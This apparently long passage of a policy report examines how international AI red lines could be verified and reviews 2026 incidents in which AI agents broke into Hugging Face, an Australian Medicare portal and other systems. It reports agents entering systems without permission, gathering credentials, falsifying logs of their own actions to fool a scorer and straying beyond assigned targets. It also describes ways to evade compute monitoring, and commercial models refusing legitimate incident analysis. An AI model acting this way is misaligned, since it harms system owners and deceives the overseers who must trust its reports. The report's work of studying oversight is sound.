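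The difficulty depends on the size of the run that the treaty forbids. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 900,000 chip-days in a 90-day period. At the conversion rate above, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 11,600 chip-days, so inspectors would have to account for 98.7% of the centre's time to rule out one such run. For 10²⁵ FLOP, 87% would be enough. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would not fit into the period. Low limits, which the most cautious people prefer, are therefore the hardest to verify.

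Verifiers could check the register by repeating some of the work it records. If the operator has falsified 1% of 10,000 entries, verifiers who repeat 300 entries chosen at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. But they need a computing cluster that both sides trust with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Baker and colleagues add that a cheat could design code and data to pass a partial re-run while hiding other work, and they list tests for such tricks as an open research problem.

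Scher and Thiergart also favour limiting how much data can enter and leave a group of chips. A chatbot's answers take up very little data, but chips that train a model together must exchange corrections that can be as large as the model itself. If 128 chips shared a connection that carried one megabyte a second, they could easily send text, but sending a 200-gigabyte set of corrections would take more than two days. The scheme would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would need physical access but no access to anyone's code.

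It would not enforce every limit, however. At the same conversion rate, 128 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months without exchanging corrections with any other group.

Baker and colleagues combine technical methods like these with evidence from people, in six "layers".

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log their own activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that one side may not trust |
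| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate total chip use, which must match the declared total | Unsolved technical problems, and probably a need for trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Effectiveness depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
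| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence through spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

According to Baker and colleagues, each layer could verify compliance alone if fully built, and using several would provide a backup if one failed. The personnel layers could offer some assurance with little preparation, but a cheater could probably evade the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

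If each layer missed a given violation half the time, six independent layers would all miss it 1.6% of the time, and three would all miss it 12.5% of the time. But the three layers closest to ready are not fully independent, because a government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

The working paper is also limited to the use of thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 chips can perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in two months, so a regime of this kind could miss runs ten times larger than 10²⁴ FLOP.

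### Records and test results that keep their secrets

Any of these checks could expose what a laboratory is working on, so the trade-off between transparency and security applies here too. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, describes a cryptographic method that could solve this problem. One party runs an agreed program on its own private data and shows the other only the result. Without seeing the data, the other party can be certain that the correct program ran on the correct data.

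Some AI chips already offer a version of this, called confidential computing, in which a sealed part of the chip runs only approved code and hides its contents from outsiders. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification Tech* (2026), a news report with little technical detail, describes two companies building on such ideas. Lucid Computing is developing software that reports, with a yes or no, whether a chip is running a particular model or training one. Amodo Design repeats parts of a data centre's work to confirm that the centre is running an approved model.

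Scher and Thiergart would use sealed computing to verify their third claim, that a test result is authentic. Inspectors would confirm that the code and weights in the sealed test match those the developer deploys, without either side seeing the other's secrets. Scher and Thiergart expect minimal versions of this soon but doubt that existing chips are secure enough to resist a determined state.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong, would require every AI system, including those a company uses only internally, to be on an approved list before deployment. Passing a standard set of evaluations could be the condition for approval.

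Such a rule has a clear breach criterion, because a model is either on the list or not. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty could also make refusal to cooperate with verifiers a violation and treat it as a sign of something worse, as states have done in nuclear non-proliferation. Inspectors would then not need to prove what a developer was hiding. This approach is the best available reply to the complaint that AI red lines have no clear point of breach, because it defines a breach by the developer's paperwork and behaviour rather than the model's abilities.

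An authentic test result can still be wrong if the model deliberately underperformed or the testers missed something. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong Ting of Tsinghua University notes that models change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise a test. Dong therefore recommends continuous verification instead of a one-time certificate, along with tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also lists audit trails, hardware checks and whistleblower protection, and stresses that developers' self-reports cannot replace outside verification.

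Dong suspects that American safety standards also serve as industrial policy, by protecting some firms and excluding others. Chinese officials might therefore object to an approved list based on American tests, or to monitoring devices built into American chips. Free Times reports that China is already sceptical of Western verification technology, and links this to a 2025 dispute over American lawmakers' suggestions for tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely.

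### Which agreements are within reach

Harack and colleagues rate five families of agreement on whether states could verify them under deliberately unfavourable conditions. They assume that developers can spread training across many sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and spies use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work.

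| Family | Example | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | Same |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, on the same condition | Same |
| Pool resources | Working towards a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
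| Regulate | Rules for computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Agreements in the first three families resemble deals that states have made before, such as those on civilian nuclear energy. States can already verify most of them, but none prohibits anything. Red lines belong to the last family, where verification is hardest. To check compliance with rules for data centres, Harack and colleagues propose installing special-purpose verification hardware in them and building a separate data centre, vetted by both sides, to analyse sensitive records without disclosing them. None of this requires a speculative breakthrough, but most of the equipment doesn't exist yet. Scher and Thiergart likewise judge that the vast majority of their methods need years of research, although inspectors with greater physical access could often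 substitute for the missing technology.

The studies agree, but they are less independent than they seem. Miles Brundage co-wrote both the RAND and Oxford papers, and Aaron Scher contributed to the Oxford paper and wrote MIRI's. The studies also use the same method, listing ways to cheat and then devising a countermeasure for each. That is a reasonable way to plan research, but nobody has yet tested a whole verification system against a state trying to beat it.

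Governments have not started on that work together. The channel and dialogue that Washington and Beijing announced in September have no verification or enforcement mechanisms (War on the Rocks, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a US think tank, recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Panda's *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026) argues from nuclear history that experts should prepare the technical work even when a political opening seems unlikely. He proposes an exchange between verification experts, which could do for AI some of what the seismologists' standing group did for the test ban.

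### A draft treaty with numbers

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also from MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues draft a treaty that uses computing power as a proxy for capabilities. It would stop countries from developing AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until they can do so safely. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and require neither for smaller ones. A coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor their use, with inspectors initially having continuing physical access.

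The draft would bar developers from training models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which it puts at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴. People could go on using existing models. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than 16 H100s or their equivalent in one place. Sixteen H100s would have cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The verifiable claim here is about the size of a training run, which doesn't directly show what the model can do. Scher and colleagues choose a low limit because, they admit, nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities. They think their plan would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but they also say that later advances could weaken it, that verification might leak sensitive information, and that the political will doesn't exist.

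Even the 16-chip allowance could be used to evade the treaty. Sixteen H100s could exceed 10²² FLOP in about a week and reach 10²⁴ in about two years. Twenty-five such sites would have 400 chips and could together complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month if they lost no efficiency. The hardware would cost about $12.5 million. Each site would be within the chip limit, but the joint run would break the treaty after about seven hours, when it passed 10²² FLOP without approval. Communication between sites would slow the run, though Harack and colleagues assume, to be safe, that the loss would be small.

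### From a red line to a checkable claim

On 24 November the Safe AI Forum, which hosted the 2024 Beijing meeting on red lines, published a paper by Chinese and Western researchers about turning broad goals into "concrete, checkable claims". *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses three complementary approaches to checking such claims: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Shih, Song and colleagues caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that arrangements acceptable to both the United States and China will need more research and testing.

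The methods in the other studies fit these labels fairly well. Inspections and interviews are oversight, because people examine evidence and judge it. Re-runs and cryptographic records offer proof that others can check without relying on the developer's word. Network taps and bandwidth limits are infrastructure, because the equipment itself records or restricts what a developer does.

The Global Call's self-replication example shows how much a red line changes when it is turned into a checkable claim. The steps below are one possible way to do this.

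| Step | Claim | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | No AI system is able to replicate without explicit human authorisation | Nothing yet, but nobody can check it |
| From ability to conduct | No system starts a running copy of itself unless a named person has approved it | Systems that could copy themselves but haven't |
| To a list of models | The rule covers registered models, those that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train | Smaller models, and any that people can already download |
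| To places | The weights of a registered model exist only in listed data centres | Copies that someone stole or saved before the register opened, and undeclared sites |
| To records | Each start of a registered model appears in a tamper-evident log with a signed approval | Whether the person who signed understood what they were approving |
| To a sample | Re-runs of randomly chosen entries match the log, and outgoing data stay below a set rate | Violations outside the sample, and slow leaks |

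Inspectors could plausibly check the last claim in a few years. Oversight would include interviewing the people who sign approvals, and cryptographic proof could show that nobody had deleted an entry in the records. Chips could go further and enforce the rules by loading only models with a valid licence. Baker and colleagues urge caution about combining verification with enforcement, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. Otherwise, whoever controlled the licences could switch off another country's AI.

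Some of the losses are tolerable. Copying out one terabyte of model weights through a connection limited to one megabyte a second would take about 12 days, which gives monitors a chance to notice.

The losses in the second and third steps are much more serious. The second drops the capability from the claim. The third leaves out models that people have already downloaded, including the kind that copied itself in the Fudan and Palisade experiments. "Authorisation" has little meaning for these models, because nobody has the authority to approve or refuse a copy of a file that thousands of people lawfully hold. The final claim protects the public from the escape of a laboratory's largest models. That is worth having, but it is much less than the campaigners' original sentence promised.

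A treaty could also require each registered model to fail an agreed test of self-replication. It would then depend partly on a capability red line again, with all the difficulties of choosing the test and trusting its result.

### How quickly a fixed limit wears out

A limit on training compute assumes that more computation brings more dangerous abilities. The assumption is roughly right at any one moment, but developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a limit of *C* operations allows what would once have taken

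*C* × *g*ᵗ

The table shows the multiplier for two illustrative rates.

| Years after signing | Efficiency improves 3 times a year | Efficiency improves 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 36 |
| 3 | 27 | 216 |

At the slower rate, a lawful run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match the 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train gpt-oss-120B within 18 months, and at the faster rate in less than a year. To keep the limit equally strict after two years, the parties would have to lower it to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP at the slower rate or 2.8 × 10²² at the faster one. After about four years at the slower rate, or two and a half at the faster one, a run of 10²² FLOP, which the draft leaves unmonitored, would achieve what a run of 10²⁴ did at signing.

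Lowering the limit also makes it harder to verify. In the data centre with 10,000 chips, inspectors could leave about 1.3% of the time unexplained at the original limit, but only 0.14% or 0.04% after two years of reductions, depending on how fast the limit falls. The limit therefore has to fall to a level where the methods for checking it reach their margin of error.

Scher and colleagues foresee this and let the parties change the thresholds. They would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence, which would slow the improvement in efficiency. But a few researchers can develop a better training method with a small cluster, or sometimes just a whiteboard. So although the limit on chips avoids the critics' objection that AI has no signature, the ban on research is open to it. The draft would enforce that ban through legal prohibitions and several kinds of verification, drawing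 on the experience of countries that have restricted nuclear and chemical weapons research.

New tools, better instructions or a little extra training can also improve a model after its main training run while using far less than 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and Thiergart accept that a future agreement may have to cover later training and the everyday running of models too, which would mean monitoring ordinary commercial use.

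Accounting for every hour of computing in known data centres would not reveal a hidden one. Free Times notes that neither Lucid's nor Amodo's method can detect training in a hidden data centre, and that both depend on the goodwill of the party being inspected. Anthropic, whose models such a limit would cover, also raised concerns about concealment in June 2026. Daley points out that a deal between Washington and Beijing would also depend on other countries that host chips and cloud services.

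The first secret run above the limit might not matter much, however. Models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP already exist and would remain in use, so a cheat who spent millions to reach that level would gain little that wasn't freely available. The danger grows as training becomes more efficient and the same hidden chips can produce new capabilities. Even a limit that can be evaded could therefore be useful for a year or two, as long as the parties used that time to improve detection.

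### Which red lines gain from a proxy

A limit on computing power would help most with a ban on developing superintelligence, as long as the largest advances still need very large training runs. It would also help, though less, with the Call's line on significant self-improvement. Inspectors could notice an AI system using a huge cluster to train its successor, but they could easily miss one that found a way to do the existing training with a tenth of the computing power, even though that might be the greater improvement.

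Authentic test results are more useful than chip counts for verifying red lines against helping people build weapons of mass destruction or against autonomous cyberattacks. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that future frontier models must undergo specific tests of how far they would increase access to such weapons, and that developers must address any unmanageable risk before large-scale deployment. An inspector could check that the right model was tested and that its developer waited for the result before deploying it at scale. Such a rule doesn't guarantee that the model is harmless, but a government that ignored it would clearly be in breach. Baker and colleagues treat compliance with the rule separately from whether it addresses the real danger, which they leave to further research.

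How much these measures help verify a red line on self-replication depends on its wording. Tracking the weights of the largest closed models and logging who starts them would help a good deal if the line prohibits unauthorised copying of those models. If it prohibits the ability to replicate, a limit on training would help almost not at all, because small downloadable models already have some of that ability. Lowering the limit enough to prevent it would mean stopping the development of ordinary software assistants.

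Verifying these substitutes helps least with a red line on deception. No level of computing power marks the point at which a model learns to mislead its testers, and a sealed chip can accurately report a test result that the model has falsified. Records could still provide evidence afterwards. If a model tells its testers that it never opened a file and a tamper-evident log shows that it did, investigators could show the log to another government. But deception that didn't contradict the log would go unnoticed.

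Red lines on how AI is used can be only partly verified this way. A chip that reports which model it is running could expose a forbidden model, but a government could conduct mass surveillance with an approved one. The LessWrong proposal would forbid uses such as covert influence campaigns and fraud, so monitors would have to examine what people do with AI. A commenter on the proposal worried that automated inspectors would raise so many false alarms that a cheat could persuade everyone to ignore the alarms. If the automated inspectors examined a million jobs a day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, human inspectors would have to investigate a thousand false alarms daily.

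None of these methods would help much to verify the ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The software that selects a target can run on a small computer inside a drone, far from any data centre, and armies are unlikely to let a rival inspect it. Harack and colleagues expect verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain politically difficult even with the most suitable methods.

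## What the incidents and company thresholds of 2026 show about breaches

No treaty body exists to run these checks. But in 2026 AI systems did several things that many people would want a red line to forbid, and the records show how long it took anyone to notice. Some of these incidents involved agents, which are programs in which a model pursues a goal by taking actions itself. In July, agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, the public library of AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic later disclosed that their agents had also entered other organisations' systems without permission.

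### Who noticed, and how long it took

The table counts each delay from the day of the incident. Dates for the Medicare case are in Australian time.

| Incident | When it happened | Who brought it to light | Who was told, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face | The public on 16 July, though OpenAI's role emerged on 21 July | 5 days to disclosure, 10 to attribution |
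| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | OpenAI | The agency responsible on 10 September, the public on 24 September | 83 days to the agency, 97 to the public |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests | From April | Anthropic | The public on 30 July | At least 91 days for the earliest |
| OpenAI agent enters a New South Wales crime statistics database | By October | OpenAI | The state government | Within 48 hours, according to OpenAI |

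The Medicare dates come from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament in November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises. Anadolu Agency reported the Anthropic disclosure in "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests" (July 2026). OpenAI's claim about New South Wales appears in Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents of this kind, but it gives no dates for calculating a delay.

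The Hugging Face case was the only one in which the victim noticed first. The company says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and that its staff then used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events. The staff first tried commercial models, which refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker, so the staff used an open-weight model on their own machines. An international inspectorate would need to plan for such refusals.

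Even with all that evidence, Hugging Face knew only that the attacker was an autonomous AI system, not whose model was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data were affected. Two days later OpenAI investigated an alert on its own network, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had collected. OpenAI reports that when the two companies shared their findings, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the server name by itself, but it would have taken much longer if the developer had wanted to hide its involvement.

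OpenAI also had earlier warnings. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May, more than six weeks before the attack, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test and advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The June case was more a failure of judgement than of detection, because staff examined forbidden conduct but no rule obliged them to treat it as serious.

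In the Medicare case, Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not notice the breach. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into the Medicare portal and copied unpublished statistics and internal files. OpenAI found the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, in a retrospective review of what Information Age calls "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It then waited another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. Its email described a security vulnerability and went to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia opened it about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent.

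The record also contains only the incidents that somebody found and disclosed, and nobody knows how many others there were. Anthropic's head of safeguards told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. That is useful, but it is a company's account of its own logs. No Chinese developer appears in the table, which could mean that Chinese developers had fewer incidents or that they disclosed fewer.

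### Whether any of this crossed a proposed red line

No government has adopted these red lines, so these events cannot have breached them, but they can still be checked against the proposed wording. The Hugging Face attack is the hardest test of that wording because it was the largest. The table uses lines from the Global Call and the IDAIS Beijing statement.

| Proposed line | Why the attack might breach it | Why it might not |
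|---|---|---|
| Replicating without explicit human authorisation (Global Call) | Hugging Face described the attacker's control software as "self-migrating", and one agent took over another's work as its successor | The software that moved was not a copy of the model, and OpenAI had started the agents itself |
| Misleading designers about the other lines (IDAIS) | Some agents falsified parts of the records of their own actions | They meant to fool an automatic scorer about how they had solved a task |
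| Autonomous cyberattacks that cause serious losses or equivalent harm (IDAIS) | The agents broke into a real company and no human directed them | Hugging Face reported access to limited data and no tampering with its public models |
| Uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure (Global Call) | The agents were on the internet and outside OpenAI's control | OpenAI had not released them, and a library of AI models may not be critical infrastructure |
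| Unduly increasing their own power and influence (IDAIS) | Some agents collected access and credentials for the general use of the group | They did it to pass a test, and "unduly" has no agreed meaning |

Most of the replication tests described earlier require a running copy of the model on another machine. The attack doesn't meet that standard, because the agents' models were running in evaluations that OpenAI had launched. But a government could fairly reply that the wording doesn't cover one reason people fear self-replication, which is that shutting down one system would not end what it was doing. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an agent that started a message board for other agents and passed on its research to a successor, which went on to organise much of the work. The project continued through different agents,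 though no model had copied itself.

Whether the agents crossed the deception line is more debatable. METR found that they did extensive research on how to alter or delete the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some falsified steps, all on a small scale. The agents believed a scorer would read those records to check whether they had solved the task honestly, but as far as METR understands, OpenAI had not set up any such check. An accuser could say that the IDAIS line forbids falsifying the record of a hacking attempt. OpenAI could reply that the agents were cheating on a test and that 7% of transcripts is too few to count as misleading anyone "consistently", as the line requires. Both positions are reasonable under the line's wording.

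The line against gaining undue power probably fits these events best, because it is worded as a rule on conduct. OpenAI itself writes that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began pursuing "access, information, credentials" that might help the group. A tribunal would still have to decide how much power is undue, but the events themselves would not be in dispute.

The other incidents are less ambiguous, mainly because they were less serious. The Medicare agent copied aggregate statistics, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. This would ordinarily count as an intrusion, but it falls well short of "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". In one of Anthropic's cases, its Mythos 5 model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, but the package was not a copy of the model.

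Existing law did not make clear how to treat these breaches. Maurice Chiodo of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk told Jose and Thomas that policymakers should begin by enforcing the laws that already make unauthorised intrusion a crime. But HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost and therefore weak evidence, reports that the agent broke no current Australian law and that the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Hugging Face did go to the police, but after OpenAI came forward, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Its chief executive said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. Most criminal law on hacking assumes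 that somebody meant to break in, but in these cases a company ran the system and no person chose the target.

### An investigation on the developer's terms

METR's work is the closest thing so far to an inspection after a breach. Two of its staff and a Redwood Research researcher contracting with METR spent six days at OpenAI. They read agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, and found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Outsiders could not have established those numbers from Hugging Face's records alone.

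The limits of the arrangement were considerable:

- OpenAI chose the period that METR would examine, 26 June to 13 July. This left out the warnings in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR says that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to its conclusions.
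- METR did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, and confirming the claims in it was outside the scope.
- The volume of material was so great that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable".

METR also admits a conflict of interest that any voluntary inspector would have. Its staff knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and they say this affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

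METR thinks a thorough inquiry would need more access than it had. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, this would include the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar episodes. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictions and argued that the law should compel access after serious incidents, citing the US agency that investigates air crashes as a model. The comparison is a good one within a single country. Air crash investigators can also work across borders because governments have agreed on which state leads an inquiry and which others may send representatives, but no such agreement exists for AI.

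OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting METR back twice to fix gaps that METR had pointed out, and for publishing its own account of the warnings it had missed. But The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that notifying a government was currently up to them. The Australian government, which had just suffered a breach, now plans to make reporting compulsory, but according to Infobae its announcement did not explain what would count as a model out of control.

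### Company thresholds in practice

The Call's organisers cite company safety frameworks as evidence that red lines can be put into practice. Two events in 2026 tested that claim.

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, the highest in its framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in "OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra" (August 2026). On 1 September OpenAI said in "Path to Astra" that Astra was its first model at that level. Two days later it began the release. It limited Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' "OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools" (September 2026).

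The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not treat Critical as a red line, which explains that sequence. Under that version, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would meet the Critical standard. The framework does not forbid OpenAI to build or sell a Critical model once the company judges the safeguards good enough. The release was therefore compatible with the framework, provided that OpenAI had set the standard and met it. An internal advisory group makes recommendations on such questions, and the company's leadership decides, with oversight from a board committee.

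The threshold had some effect. It coincided with a pause, restrictions on access and a public announcement, none of which the law required. But it sets a condition rather than a prohibition, which matters if negotiators want to copy it into a treaty. The April 2025 text also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Axios reported in August that OpenAI intended to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack. The new rules may well be better, but OpenAI would still both write them and judge whether it had followed them.

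The date of the crossing is also open to dispute. The 2025 text describes Critical, in part, as the ability to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. In its technical report on July's events, OpenAI wrote that autonomous agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments". The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release. An outsider could argue that this model had reached Critical seven weeks before OpenAI applied the label to Astra, and that the halt should have come then. OpenAI could answer that hundreds of agents working together are not one model, and that they relied partly on passwords left exposed on the internet. No outside body had the authority to settle the dispute.

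In OpenAI's own tests, Astra kept to its authorised target far more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute published results on 28 September that pointed the other way. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, a pre-release Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, against 6.3% for Sol, according to The Next Web's "GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests" (September 2026). The tests differed, so both results may be accurate. But the ranking of the two models under a treaty would have depended on which results it used, and the institute's became public 25 days after Astra's release began.

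Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 24 February, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" (February 2026). Anthropic's reasoning is understandable, since a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one. Arms-control specialists give the same reason for the rarity of unilateral restraint. The policy is public, so anyone could see that the pledge was gone.

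It is harder for outsiders to tell whether a model has crossed one of Anthropic's thresholds. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, its automated tests of AI research ability no longer gave useful evidence, because the model did too well on them. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. Eleven thought it unlikely that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Three thought it likely, and two thought it already could. Anthropic went back to those five, who had either had a different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection, and it reported the result as none out of 16. The five may well have misunderstood the question, but following up on just the answers that would have triggered stricter rules can only lower the count. Outsiders also could not repeat the survey.

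Before the July attack, Goldstein complained in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* that the industry may "grade its own homework". The company thresholds of 2026 mostly support his complaint. He still concluded that the companies would have to lead on safety, because Washington was probably years from agreeing on rules.

### The case for lines on conduct

Several parties who had no reason to coordinate their stories held evidence of what the AI systems did. This evidence included Hugging Face's event log, OpenAI's monitoring alerts, the agents' own messages, and the email to Services Australia. A senator's request also made public almost 100 pages of Australian government correspondence. The evidence of what the systems could do consisted of a label chosen by OpenAI and a staff survey at Anthropic. Before July, people outside OpenAI had no way to know that its internal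 model could do what it then did, and afterwards they needed no test to establish it.

A red line on conduct could be short. For example, a treaty could oblige each state to ensure that no AI system run by its developers enters another party's computers without permission, and that the developer reports any such entry to the victim within 72 hours. All four incidents in the first table would breach the first requirement, and nobody would have to define deception or count copying tasks. Developers could not use accident as a defence, because neither their motives nor the agents' would matter.

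The second half depends on when the clock starts. If it starts when the developer finds out, OpenAI complied in July, because it told Hugging Face the day after the alert that led it to the attack, but it missed the Medicare deadline by nearly four weeks. However, a developer that never checks its logs would never start the clock. Critics could also say that OpenAI's clock for July should have started on 27 June, when its staff saw the agents misbehaving and let them continue. If the clock starts with the event, OpenAI missed the deadline in both cases, and developers would have a strong reason to monitor their agents in real time. OpenAI says it now does so, and credits this for its 48-hour notice to New South Wales.

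Supporters of capability lines can reasonably object that a conduct line comes into play only after something has gone wrong. That was tolerable in the case of a statistics portal. But Goldstein cites the warning in Henry Kissinger's last book that trial and error is no strategy when there is only one trial. If the first breach could be a pandemic or a system that nobody can switch off, identifying the culprit within ten days is not much use. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", but the warning is useful only if governments can act on the ability it revealed before someone uses that ability for something worse.

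But capability tests are themselves risky. The Hugging Face attack took place during an evaluation of hacking ability, with some safeguards deliberately off to show what the models could do. Anthropic's three breaches happened during misconfigured tests. A treaty that required more such tests on stronger models would create more chances for accidents like these unless it also set rules for containing the tests. Those rules would be red lines on conduct, and an inspector could check compliance with them.

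A model's conduct when left to work also seems to have prompted the firmest act of restraint by a company this year. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests, according to Reuters' "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (September 2026). OpenAI ran those tests itself, and the public learned of the decision from a newspaper.

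These results can support two different conclusions about a treaty. A campaigner can point out that in a year without any inspectorate, people detected a sophisticated attack within days and traced it to its source within ten days, and a company declared its own model dangerous and restricted it. The campaigner can argue that compulsory reporting and investigators with a right of entry should make the next case go faster. A sceptic can answer that every step relied on a victim with unusually good security, a developer willing to confess, or journalists and legislators free to demand documents. A treaty between rivals would have to assume that these conditions are absent, and a breach would then be more likely to resemble the Medicare portal case, in which the victim never saw the intrusion and the only record was in the logs of the company that caused it.
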